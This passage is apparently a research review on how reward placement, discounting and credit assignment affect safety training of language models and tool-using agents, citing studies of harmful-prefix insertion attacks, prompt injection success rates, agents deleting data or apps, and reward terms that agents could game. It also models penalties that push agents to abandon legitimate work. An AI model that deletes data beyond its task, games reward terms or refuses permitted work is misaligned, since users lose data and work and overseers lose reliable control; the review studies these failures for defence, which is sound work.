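Δₜ equals the undiscounted cost advantage from a perfect critic. The zero-gradient result therefore means that an action that cannot change the outcome has zero advantage.

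In practice, harm is rarely settled so completely, because a model might stop halfway and withdraw what it wrote. For these cases, Young defines the harm information Iₜ = E[Δₜ²] and proves that the gradient at position t is at most proportional to √Iₜ. When the safety term is weak relative to the KL term, the KL divergence at each position is at most on the order of Iₜ, which fits the pattern Qi and colleagues measured. Updates to shared parameters can still change the model's probabilities beyond the horizon, but Young proves that those changes are uncorrelated with harm.

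Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety, however good the optimization, is too strong for training on fixed data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The rejected responses contain late harmful tokens that the model would rarely generate itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used DPO in stages and measured how strongly the model suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. The measure rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with staged DPO, which used no position weights.

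### A penalty for failing to recover

To create a gradient beyond the harm horizon, Young adds a recovery penalty to the objective:

λ E[Harm] + μ E_Q[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (1 − Pθ(yₜ ∈ R | y₍<ₜ₎)) ] + KL(Pθ ‖ P_base)

R is a set of recovery tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, and Q is a collection of harmful partial responses. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the harm and recovery terms; they are not the GAE parameter or the Lagrange multiplier. Because Q supplies the harmful beginnings, the model gets a training signal from them even if it would never write them itself.

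Beyond the horizon, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of a recovery token by μγᵗ⁻¹. If the base model chooses such a token with probability at least p after every partial response in Q, the trained model does so at every position up to T with probability at least

σ(logit(p) + μγᵀ⁻¹)

With p = 0.01, μ = 5 and T = 100, logit(p) is −4.60. Without discounting, logit(p) + μ is 0.40, which gives a guaranteed probability of about 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at position 100 keeps only 37% of its strength, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.06. With γ = 0.95, it falls to 0.0103, barely above the base model. Raising μ to 13.5 would restore it to 0.60 at γ = 0.99, but would make the penalty far stronger than necessary near the start.

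Setting γ to 1 also has a drawback, because KL penalties add up over a long response. At 0.60, the policy diverges from the base model by about 2.1 nats at each position.

The formula assumes that the recovery and KL terms give each partial response the same weight. But the KL term in the objective averages over the model's own outputs, where harmful beginnings may be very rare, so the optimal shift could be larger than the formula predicts.

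The guarantee applies to each position separately, so a model that keeps writing gets several chances to recover. With a 0.06 probability of recovering at each token, it would recover within 20 tokens about 71% of the time if the attempts were independent. An agent may have only one chance, because a deletion command, for example, takes effect as soon as it runs.

Young's paper contains no experiments. It warns that refusing midway can be worse than finishing with some context, and that μ may have to be impractically large where the base model almost never recovers.

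### Autoregressive consistency and incomplete learning

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace shallow safety to a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Given the first words of a refusal, the model already predicts the rest well before training, so training has little left to correct. They prove that if the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is at most proportional to √(2ε).

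For ε = 0.01 this factor is 0.14. But Lyu and colleagues regard probabilities around 0.5 as high in ordinary text, and there the factor is 1, so the bound no longer implies any suppression. They therefore describe their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not reinforcement learning.

The same tendency should also make models vulnerable in the middle of a response. The researchers inserted short harmful passages at random points in refusals and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued with harmful content in more than 75% of cases. Training only on harmful openings would not cover these later insertions. Their own method tries 32 random insertion points for each example, picks the one where the model most favors a harmful continuation, and trains the model to return to the refusal. The table gives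 the percentage of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat after inserted passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training | Inserted mid-refusal | Placed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 / 85.8 | 75.3 / 84.3 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4 / 34.3 | 3.8 / 20.9 |
| Recovery from inserted passages | 2.7 / 5.9 | 6.5 / 21.2 |

Recovery training worked best at the positions it covered. When responses began with 25 tokens of harmful text, 13.8% of Gemma-2-9b-it's responses were harmful after training on inserted passages, compared with 7.1% after training on openings.

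In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training signal weakens at later positions and leaves safety training unfinished there. To find the unfinished parts, they look for "base-favored" tokens, to which the original model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words.

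This is an imperfect indicator. Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, even if training is complete. Bach and colleagues also counted more of these tokens at early positions in harmful contexts (45) than at later ones (35), although they expect the later positions to be less well trained.

Their remedy nevertheless worked well. It penalizes the top 100 base-favored tokens in harmful contexts and trains the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of safety training. In tests that began with harmful text, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Recovery examples did almost as well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at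 0.8%.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model may continue a harmful response even when its internal state registers the harm late in the response. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply at different points in a response. The deeper these tokens were, the more clearly the model's internal state at them distinguished harmful from harmless text.

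### What carries over to agents

In a chat response, the decision to comply may determine most of the harm within a few tokens. A tool-using agent can do new harm at any turn, so its harm horizon may be near the end of the episode. The zero-gradient result would then not necessarily apply to late actions. This is an inference from Young's formula, as Young analyzes only single responses and leaves credit between turns to future work.

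Applying the formula to the running example gives the following harm information, with each turn as one action:

| Agents with broad access that delete | Turn 20 | Turn 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.06 (37.5% of the total) | 0.10 (62.5%) |
| One in a hundred | 0.000024 (0.6%) | 0.00396 (99.4%) |

As deletions become rare, nearly all the information about harm is concentrated at turn 90, so the agent learns mainly to avoid the deletion itself. This is the reverse of shallow safety, and weighting later turns more heavily would strengthen the effect. Turns 91 to 99 receive no safety gradient unless the agent can still affect the harm, for example by restoring the records.

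Tests of agents also suggest that the early steps of an episode don't determine whether harm occurs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety rule stated many turns earlier, without any attack. Agents using GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5%. The paper proves that a violation eventually becomes certain unless the risk per turn falls fast enough for its sum over all turns to stay finite. A constant risk of 0.1% per turn gives a 9.5% chance of a violation in 100 turns and 63% in 1,000.

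*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same scenarios with limits of 4 and 10 turns. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, and for failures that build up over many steps it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The longer limit also gave the simulated attacker more opportunities. Neither study measured training gradients.

Recovery training may carry over better than a fixed schedule of weights. Developers could start episodes just after turn 20, when the agent already holds the administrator's credential, and reward the agent for giving it up. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest varying the starting point widely. Recovery training would teach the agent what to do once it has excessive access, but it would not directly discourage the agent from taking that access.

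### Weights that rise with position

In reinforcement learning, a weight w(t) can multiply either the cost cₜ or the advantage Aₜ. Weighting the cost also scales the penalty passed back to earlier decisions, while weighting the advantage scales only the update at turn t. For positive weights, weighting the advantage is the same as multiplying that turn's term in PPO's loss by w(t). It also scales the task reward's influence unless developers apply the weight only to the cost advantage.

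The choice w(t) = γ⁻ᵗ is meant to cancel discounting from the start of the episode. Whether it does depends on the update, because standard code already drops the factor γᵗ. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the weight of the penalty in the running example is:

| Update | Deletion (turn 90) | Enabling decision (turn 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Exact gradient, γ⁻ᵗ on the advantage | 1 | 0.495 |
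| Exact gradient, γ⁻ᵗ on the cost | 1 | 1 |
| Usual update | 1 | 0.495 |
| Usual update, γ⁻ᵗ on the advantage | 2.47 | 0.605 |
| Usual update, γ⁻ᵗ on the cost | 2.47 | 1.22 |

Weighting the advantage in the exact gradient only reproduces the usual update. Weighting the cost in that gradient gives both decisions the full penalty, but setting γ to 1 for costs also does this and is simpler. With γ = 0.99 per token, the weight at the start of turn 90 would be about 10⁷⁸.

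No published experiment appears to have tested a safety loss with rising weights in a multi-turn agent. The closest tests use mathematics problems and measure accuracy. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, give two reasons why position should matter. Returns from later tokens vary less, which favors late tokens, but GRPO's group average is a more accurate baseline near the start, which favors early ones. One of their variants multiplies the loss at token t by

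1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … + (γλ)ᵗ

With γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, this rises from 1 toward 100 and passes 50 after about 70 tokens. In the running example, it would be nearly the same at turns 20 and 90.

The main version of GRPO-λ instead applies the decaying weights to the log-probabilities of earlier tokens. When every token has the same advantage, this gives full weight to most of the response and less to its last tokens, roughly the opposite of rising weights. GRPO-λ improved average accuracy on five benchmarks by more than 3 points, and by 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Since all the variants improved on GRPO, these results are not evidence for rising weights in particular.

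Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, adjust GRPO's advantages by position to emphasize later tokens, and report better results than their baselines on mathematics. When they replaced individual uncertain tokens with the model's most probable alternative, early replacements changed the accuracy of the final answer considerably, while late ones had little effect. By contrast, an agent's deletion late in an episode can decide the outcome on its own.

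Weights can also depend on evidence about each turn. *Self-Credit* (2026) multiplies an episode's advantage by a per-turn weight based on which turns the model cites as useful. A safety version could give more weight to the turns a monitor identifies as causes of a violation, wherever they occur.

### Variance, late refusals and early harm

Unequal weights make training noisier. If every turn contributes independent noise of the same size, an average over 100 turns with weights of 0.99⁻ᵗ is as noisy as an ordinary average over 92 turns. With weights of 0.95⁻ᵗ, it is as noisy as an ordinary average over 39 turns, and the last ten turns hold 40% of the total weight.

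*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) limits this problem by keeping token weights within a fixed range and their average at 1. For an agent, fixing the average makes a turn's weight depend on the episode's length. If weights rise linearly from 0 to 2, turn 90 of a 100-turn episode has a weight of 1.82. If the agent continues after the deletion and the episode reaches 200 turns, the weight on turn 90 falls to 0.90.

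Normalization can also cause problems. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) multiplied the reward by 1.5 or 3 for tokens that set the values in a tool call. This improved GRPO but destabilized PPO, and the paper attributes the instability to normalization across the batch. It studied tool use in several languages, not safety.

Penalties that grow with each turn could also make an agent refuse legitimate work late in an episode. Suppose developers use undiscounted returns and multiply a base penalty of 1 by 0.95⁻ᵗ at turn t, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless database writes. A necessary write has an expected penalty of only 0.013 at turn 5, but 1.01 at turn 90, which is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. At turn 90, the agent therefore gets a higher expected return by stopping, which could leave the database half updated.

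*RLNVR* (2025) describes a similar failure in a language model. Several penalties together outweighed the positive rewards, and the model learned to repeat simple text because that was the safest way to avoid them. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. The paper recommends keeping the combined penalties below half the typical reward, but a penalty that small could not deter a deletion that helps the agent earn the full reward. For serious harms, reducing false alarms is a better solution.

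The same schedule gives the agent a reason to do harm early. If deleting the records brings a gain of 3 at any turn and the basic penalty is 1, the weighted penalty stays below 3 through turn 21, so the agent would learn to delete the records by then. A constant penalty above 3 would deter the deletion at every turn.

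## Safety rewards in the training of tool-using agents

Published methods for training tool-using agents to be safe rarely weight turns by position. Most give the whole episode a single score, and their episodes are much shorter than the running example.

### MOSAIC: a judge compares whole episodes

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MOSAIC. At each turn the agent writes a plan, may add a separate block of safety reasoning, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. A refusal ends the episode.

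They train with GRPO on about 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and some have both a safe and an unsafe solution. Episodes last at most 20 turns. The agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie half a point, so the alignment score runs from 0 to 3. The reward is

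alignment score + format score (0 to 2) − length penalty

where the length penalty for a turn of L tokens is max(0, (L − 400)/400).

The table gives results before and after training. The harm score and benign refusals come from AgentHarm, a set of paired harmful and harmless tasks. The other columns come from Agent Security Bench, which plants malicious instructions in the user's prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

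| Model | Harm score | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Benign tasks refused | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

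Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. Each row shows one training run, and results vary widely between runs. Six more runs of Qwen2.5-7B gave harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15.

Two ablations used the same 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the separate safety block reduced the share of harmful tasks the agent refused from 87% to 59%, but it also reduced the success rate of indirect attacks from 33% to 24%. When the judge labeled each episode as appropriate or inappropriate instead of comparing episodes, indirect attacks succeeded 44% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such labels give GRPO no signal when all four episodes get the same label, whereas comparisons can still rank the episodes.

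Comparisons could also discourage agents from taking broad access in episodes without a deletion. Suppose two of four agents take narrow access, one takes broad access harmlessly, and one takes broad access and deletes the records. If the judge counts both unneeded access and the deletion as harmful, the scores are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. The harmless agent with broad access is 0.5 below the group's mean of 1.5. If the judge counts only the deletion as harmful, the other three agents score 2 each, and the harmless agent with broad access is 0.5 above the mean. The second outcome may be more likely, because the judge's instructions are to treat an action as harmful only when it is clearly unsafe.

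In that second case, the deletion lowers the alignment score by 2 points relative to the other episodes. The format score can cancel this completely, because a safe episode with the worst format scores the same as a perfectly formatted deletion. So can a length penalty of 2, which requires a 1,200-token turn. The running example's 200-token turns incur no length penalty, nor would an average turn from the trained Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged about 1,000 to 1,200 tokens per turn before training and about 260 afterward. Agarwal and colleagues did not train without the length term, so its effect on safety is unknown.

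### RUBAS: a checklist for the whole episode

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026) scores each episode on four dimensions: tool use, the arguments passed to tools, the safety of the response, and helpfulness. A language model writes a checklist for each task, and ordinary programs check every item except whether the agent refused. Each dimension gets a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of the four scores.

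The training set has 2,353 synthetic tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 are legitimate but risky, and 118 are benign. Training uses GRPO with eight episodes per task and at most four turns per episode. The table compares RUBAS with two simpler rewards, one from rules about refusing and calling tools and the other from a safety classifier. Risk is the average failure rate or harm score over four safety benchmarks.

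| Model | Risk before training | Rules | Classifier | RUBAS | Function-calling score, before → after RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% | 83.7% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% | 85.3% → 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | collapsed | collapsed | 28.2% | 68.4% → 71.0% |

The advantage over the simpler rewards is clear for the smallest model but under two points for Qwen3-14B. All three rewards score the whole episode, so the comparison tests the effect of what the score measures, not of where in the episode training applies it.

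Removing one dimension at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's reward had mixed effects. Removing the response dimension lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing the tool-use dimension lowered it by 5.7. Removing the argument dimension raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered the function-calling score by 3.8. Removing the helpfulness dimension lowered the function-calling score by 2.1 points.

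For legitimate but risky tasks, tool use and helpfulness each have a weight of 2.5, out of a total of 8.5. If the running example counted as such a task, an agent that completed it but failed the whole tool-use dimension would score 0.41, and so would an agent that did no harm but failed the whole helpfulness dimension. A penalty of 1 produced the same tie in the first section. If the deletion failed only one of four equally weighted tool-use checks, the first agent would score 0.85.

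Two other reward terms can compete with safety. The reward falls by 0.6 if the agent leaves the reasoning before its final response empty, so an otherwise flawless episode scores 0.40, slightly less than the episode with the deletion. An episode that runs out of tokens gets a flat −0.5, so an agent that has already earned −1 would gain by running over the limit.

Loye and colleagues also describe a test in which a user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Agents trained with three of the other methods deleted a banking app and a camera app, while the RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues present this as recognizing the risk, but the reason given in the agent's printed reasoning is that it had no tool for checking the apps' sizes.

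### SafeSearch: rewards for individual queries

A search agent that answers a harmful question often makes a harmful query first. The query resembles a decision that enables a later violation, and the answer resembles the violation itself. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) scores both the query and the answer.

The training used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on about 79,000 ordinary questions and 12,000 adversarial prompts, with at most three searches per episode. On the adversarial prompts, an unsafe final answer gets −1.5 and a safe one gets 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it is. Each safe query also gets +1 and each unsafe one −3.5, at the token that closes the query. These query scores are weighted at only 0.01 relative to the answer's score.

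The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training reward | Harmful answers | Episodes with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4% / 36.3% / 87.3% | 72.8% / 68.6% / 62.5% |
| SafeSearch | 2.2% / 0.2% / 1.9% | 21.8% / 4.9% / 8.5% |
| Without query scores | 8.9% / 5.8% / 3.6% | 41.9% / 27.9% / 31.5% |
| Without helpfulness | 2.6% / 1.6% / 1.9% | 31.9% / 19.9% / 12.5% |
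| Without either | 3.0% / 0.2% / 0.3% | 15.3% / 1.4% / 1.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the same judge model scored the training and these tests. A stronger judge rated 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7% of the SafeSearch agent's answers as harmful on the three test sets, compared with 34.5%, 40.6% and 91.5% for the agent trained only on correct answers. The smaller model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the third set.

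The query scores reduced harm when the reward also included helpfulness, but not consistently without it. The helpfulness scale likely explains this because it encourages risky answers. A plain refusal earns 1 and a fully helpful answer earns 4, so attempting a full answer has a higher expected reward than refusing unless the chance of an unsafe answer exceeds about 55%. Format has less influence here than in MOSAIC because a safe but malformed answer gets −0.1, well above the −1.5 for an unsafe one.

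This is the most direct evidence that scoring an early step reduces harm at a later one. But the ablation removes the query scores instead of moving them to the end of the episode, so it does not isolate the effect of their placement. The agent also searched less often, which accounts for at least part of the effect.

SafeSearch multiplies the second query's score by 0.9 and the third's by 0.81. Unlike γ in the usual policy update, this factor weakens the penalty even on the turn of the violation. The same schedule would leave less than 0.01% of the penalty by turn 90, and the limit of three scored queries would reduce it to zero. Zhan and colleagues varied the weight of the query scores and found that every positive weight they tested led to less harm than a weight of zero, but they did not vary the 0.9 factor.

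*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) also penalizes queries, but without a judge. It runs a frozen copy of the starting model up to the token that opens a search, and bases the penalty on how closely the copy's internal state matches a direction associated with harmful searches. In GRPO training on only harmless questions, the penalty restored the search safety of two starting models, of 7 and 3 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy.

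### Training against destructive actions at OpenAI

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes training that closely resembles the running example. OpenAI had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model if it never reverted them during the episode. The system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, already had a section on avoiding data-destructive actions.

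Under GRPO, rewarding episodes without a reversion is equivalent to penalizing episodes with one, because the two schemes differ by a constant that is removed when the group's mean is subtracted. The simulated user may matter more than this choice, since it gives the agent many chances to misbehave. In the earlier example of rare deletions, about 97% of groups of eight contained no violation. If conflicting edits raised the violation rate to 20% of episodes, only 17% of groups would contain none.

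OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including data loss and excessive access. The comparison is between finished models, so it does not show which part of the training helped.

### Where to place the signal

The table gives the direct weight of a safety penalty in the running example, for γ = 1 and one step per turn. The PPO rows use λ = 0.95 and a critic whose estimates don't respond to the access.

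| Placement | Enabling decision (turn 20) | Deletion (turn 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the episode, GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| One score on the last turn (turn 99), PPO | 0.017 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on the deletion call, PPO | 0.028 | 1 |
| Penalty on the deletion call, each turn learning only from its own score | 0 | 1 |

MOSAIC and RUBAS correspond to the first row, in which every turn gets the same blame. Moving the penalty to the deletion call changes nothing if GRPO then sums the episode's rewards. It helps only with a critic or another method that assigns credit to each turn separately.

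Scoring every turn would allow a separate penalty for the broad access at turn 20, but the judge would have to recognize the access as excessive at that point. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless turns, 63% of harmless 100-turn episodes would contain at least one false penalty. Positive scores for safe turns, like those in SafeSearch, would also reward an agent for adding idle turns unless developers capped them.

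### How safety changes over an interaction

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 2,500 simulated episodes averaging 14.7 turns. A simulated user works through a task with the agent and, in the adversarial episodes, tries to get the agent to break a policy. The table shows the percentage of adversarial episodes that ended in an unsafe action under different turn limits.

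| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

Every model had more failures in longer interactions, but this doesn't mean the agents became less careful, because they also had more chances to fail. If the shorter tests match the opening turns of the longer ones, GPT-4o's risk of failure fell from 5% on the first turn to about 2% per turn up to turn 8, and about 1% per turn after that.

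Asif and colleagues also plot the timing of 16 failures. None came in the first four turns, half had happened by turn 11, and all had by turn 19. The failures come late partly because many of the attacks begin with legitimate requests and gradually add pressure before the unsafe request.

Agents that refused early often acted unsafely later. GPT-4o initially refused in 57% of adversarial episodes, and 27% of those ended in an unsafe action. For Mistral Large 3, 60% of the episodes with an initial refusal ended that way. The results for four of the strongest models are inconsistent. For example, 4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's adversarial episodes reportedly turned unsafe after a refusal, but only 2% were unsafe in total.

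MOSAIC would not directly train an agent to keep refusing, because its episodes end when the agent refuses. Developers could continue some episodes after a refusal by having a simulated user rephrase the request or claim to have approval.

### Testing whether credit assignment is the cause

Even if the risk per turn rises during an episode, discounting or credit assignment may not be the cause of the failures. The agent might lose track of an instruction in a long context, meet harder requests later, or face an attacker who has learned from its earlier replies. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22% when the simulated user adapted to the agent's replies and 11% when it did not see them. An agent trained on four-turn episodes may also behave differently at turn 90 because its training included no episodes that long.

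None of the training experiments described so far reports how violation rates by turn change with γ, λ, normalization, or cost weights. SafeSearch varies a weight but reports harm per episode, and BLINDSPOT varies the number of turns but not the training. Discounting would also have much less effect in short episodes. At γ = 0.99 per turn, a penalty keeps 97% of its weight over 3 turns, 83% over 19, and 49% over 70.

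A controlled comparison would start from one model and train copies that differ in a single setting, such as γ = 1 against γ = 0.95. Every episode would offer a choice between broad and narrow access and, later, a chance to delete records. The experimenters would randomly vary the delay between the choice and the chance to delete, while keeping episode length, task difficulty and the penalty the same. They would measure how often agents take broad access, how often those with broad access delete the records when they have the chance, and how often agents complete the task.

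Discounting and long contexts would produce different results. If discounting is the cause, agents trained at γ = 0.95 should take broad access more often as the delay grows, and agents trained at γ = 1 should change much less. The deletion rate among agents with access should depend little on the delay, because the usual update penalizes the deletion in full. If long contexts are the cause, safety should decline at both values of γ, and probably in the untrained model too. Starting some tests from identical saved states just before turn 90 would separate the decision to delete from everything that led up to it.

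The same design would work for λ, normalization, KL penalties, cost weights and the placement of the signal. It would need about 2,300 episodes per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1% and 2%. It would also need several training runs per setting, because a single run could easily be misleading, as MOSAIC's repeated runs show.
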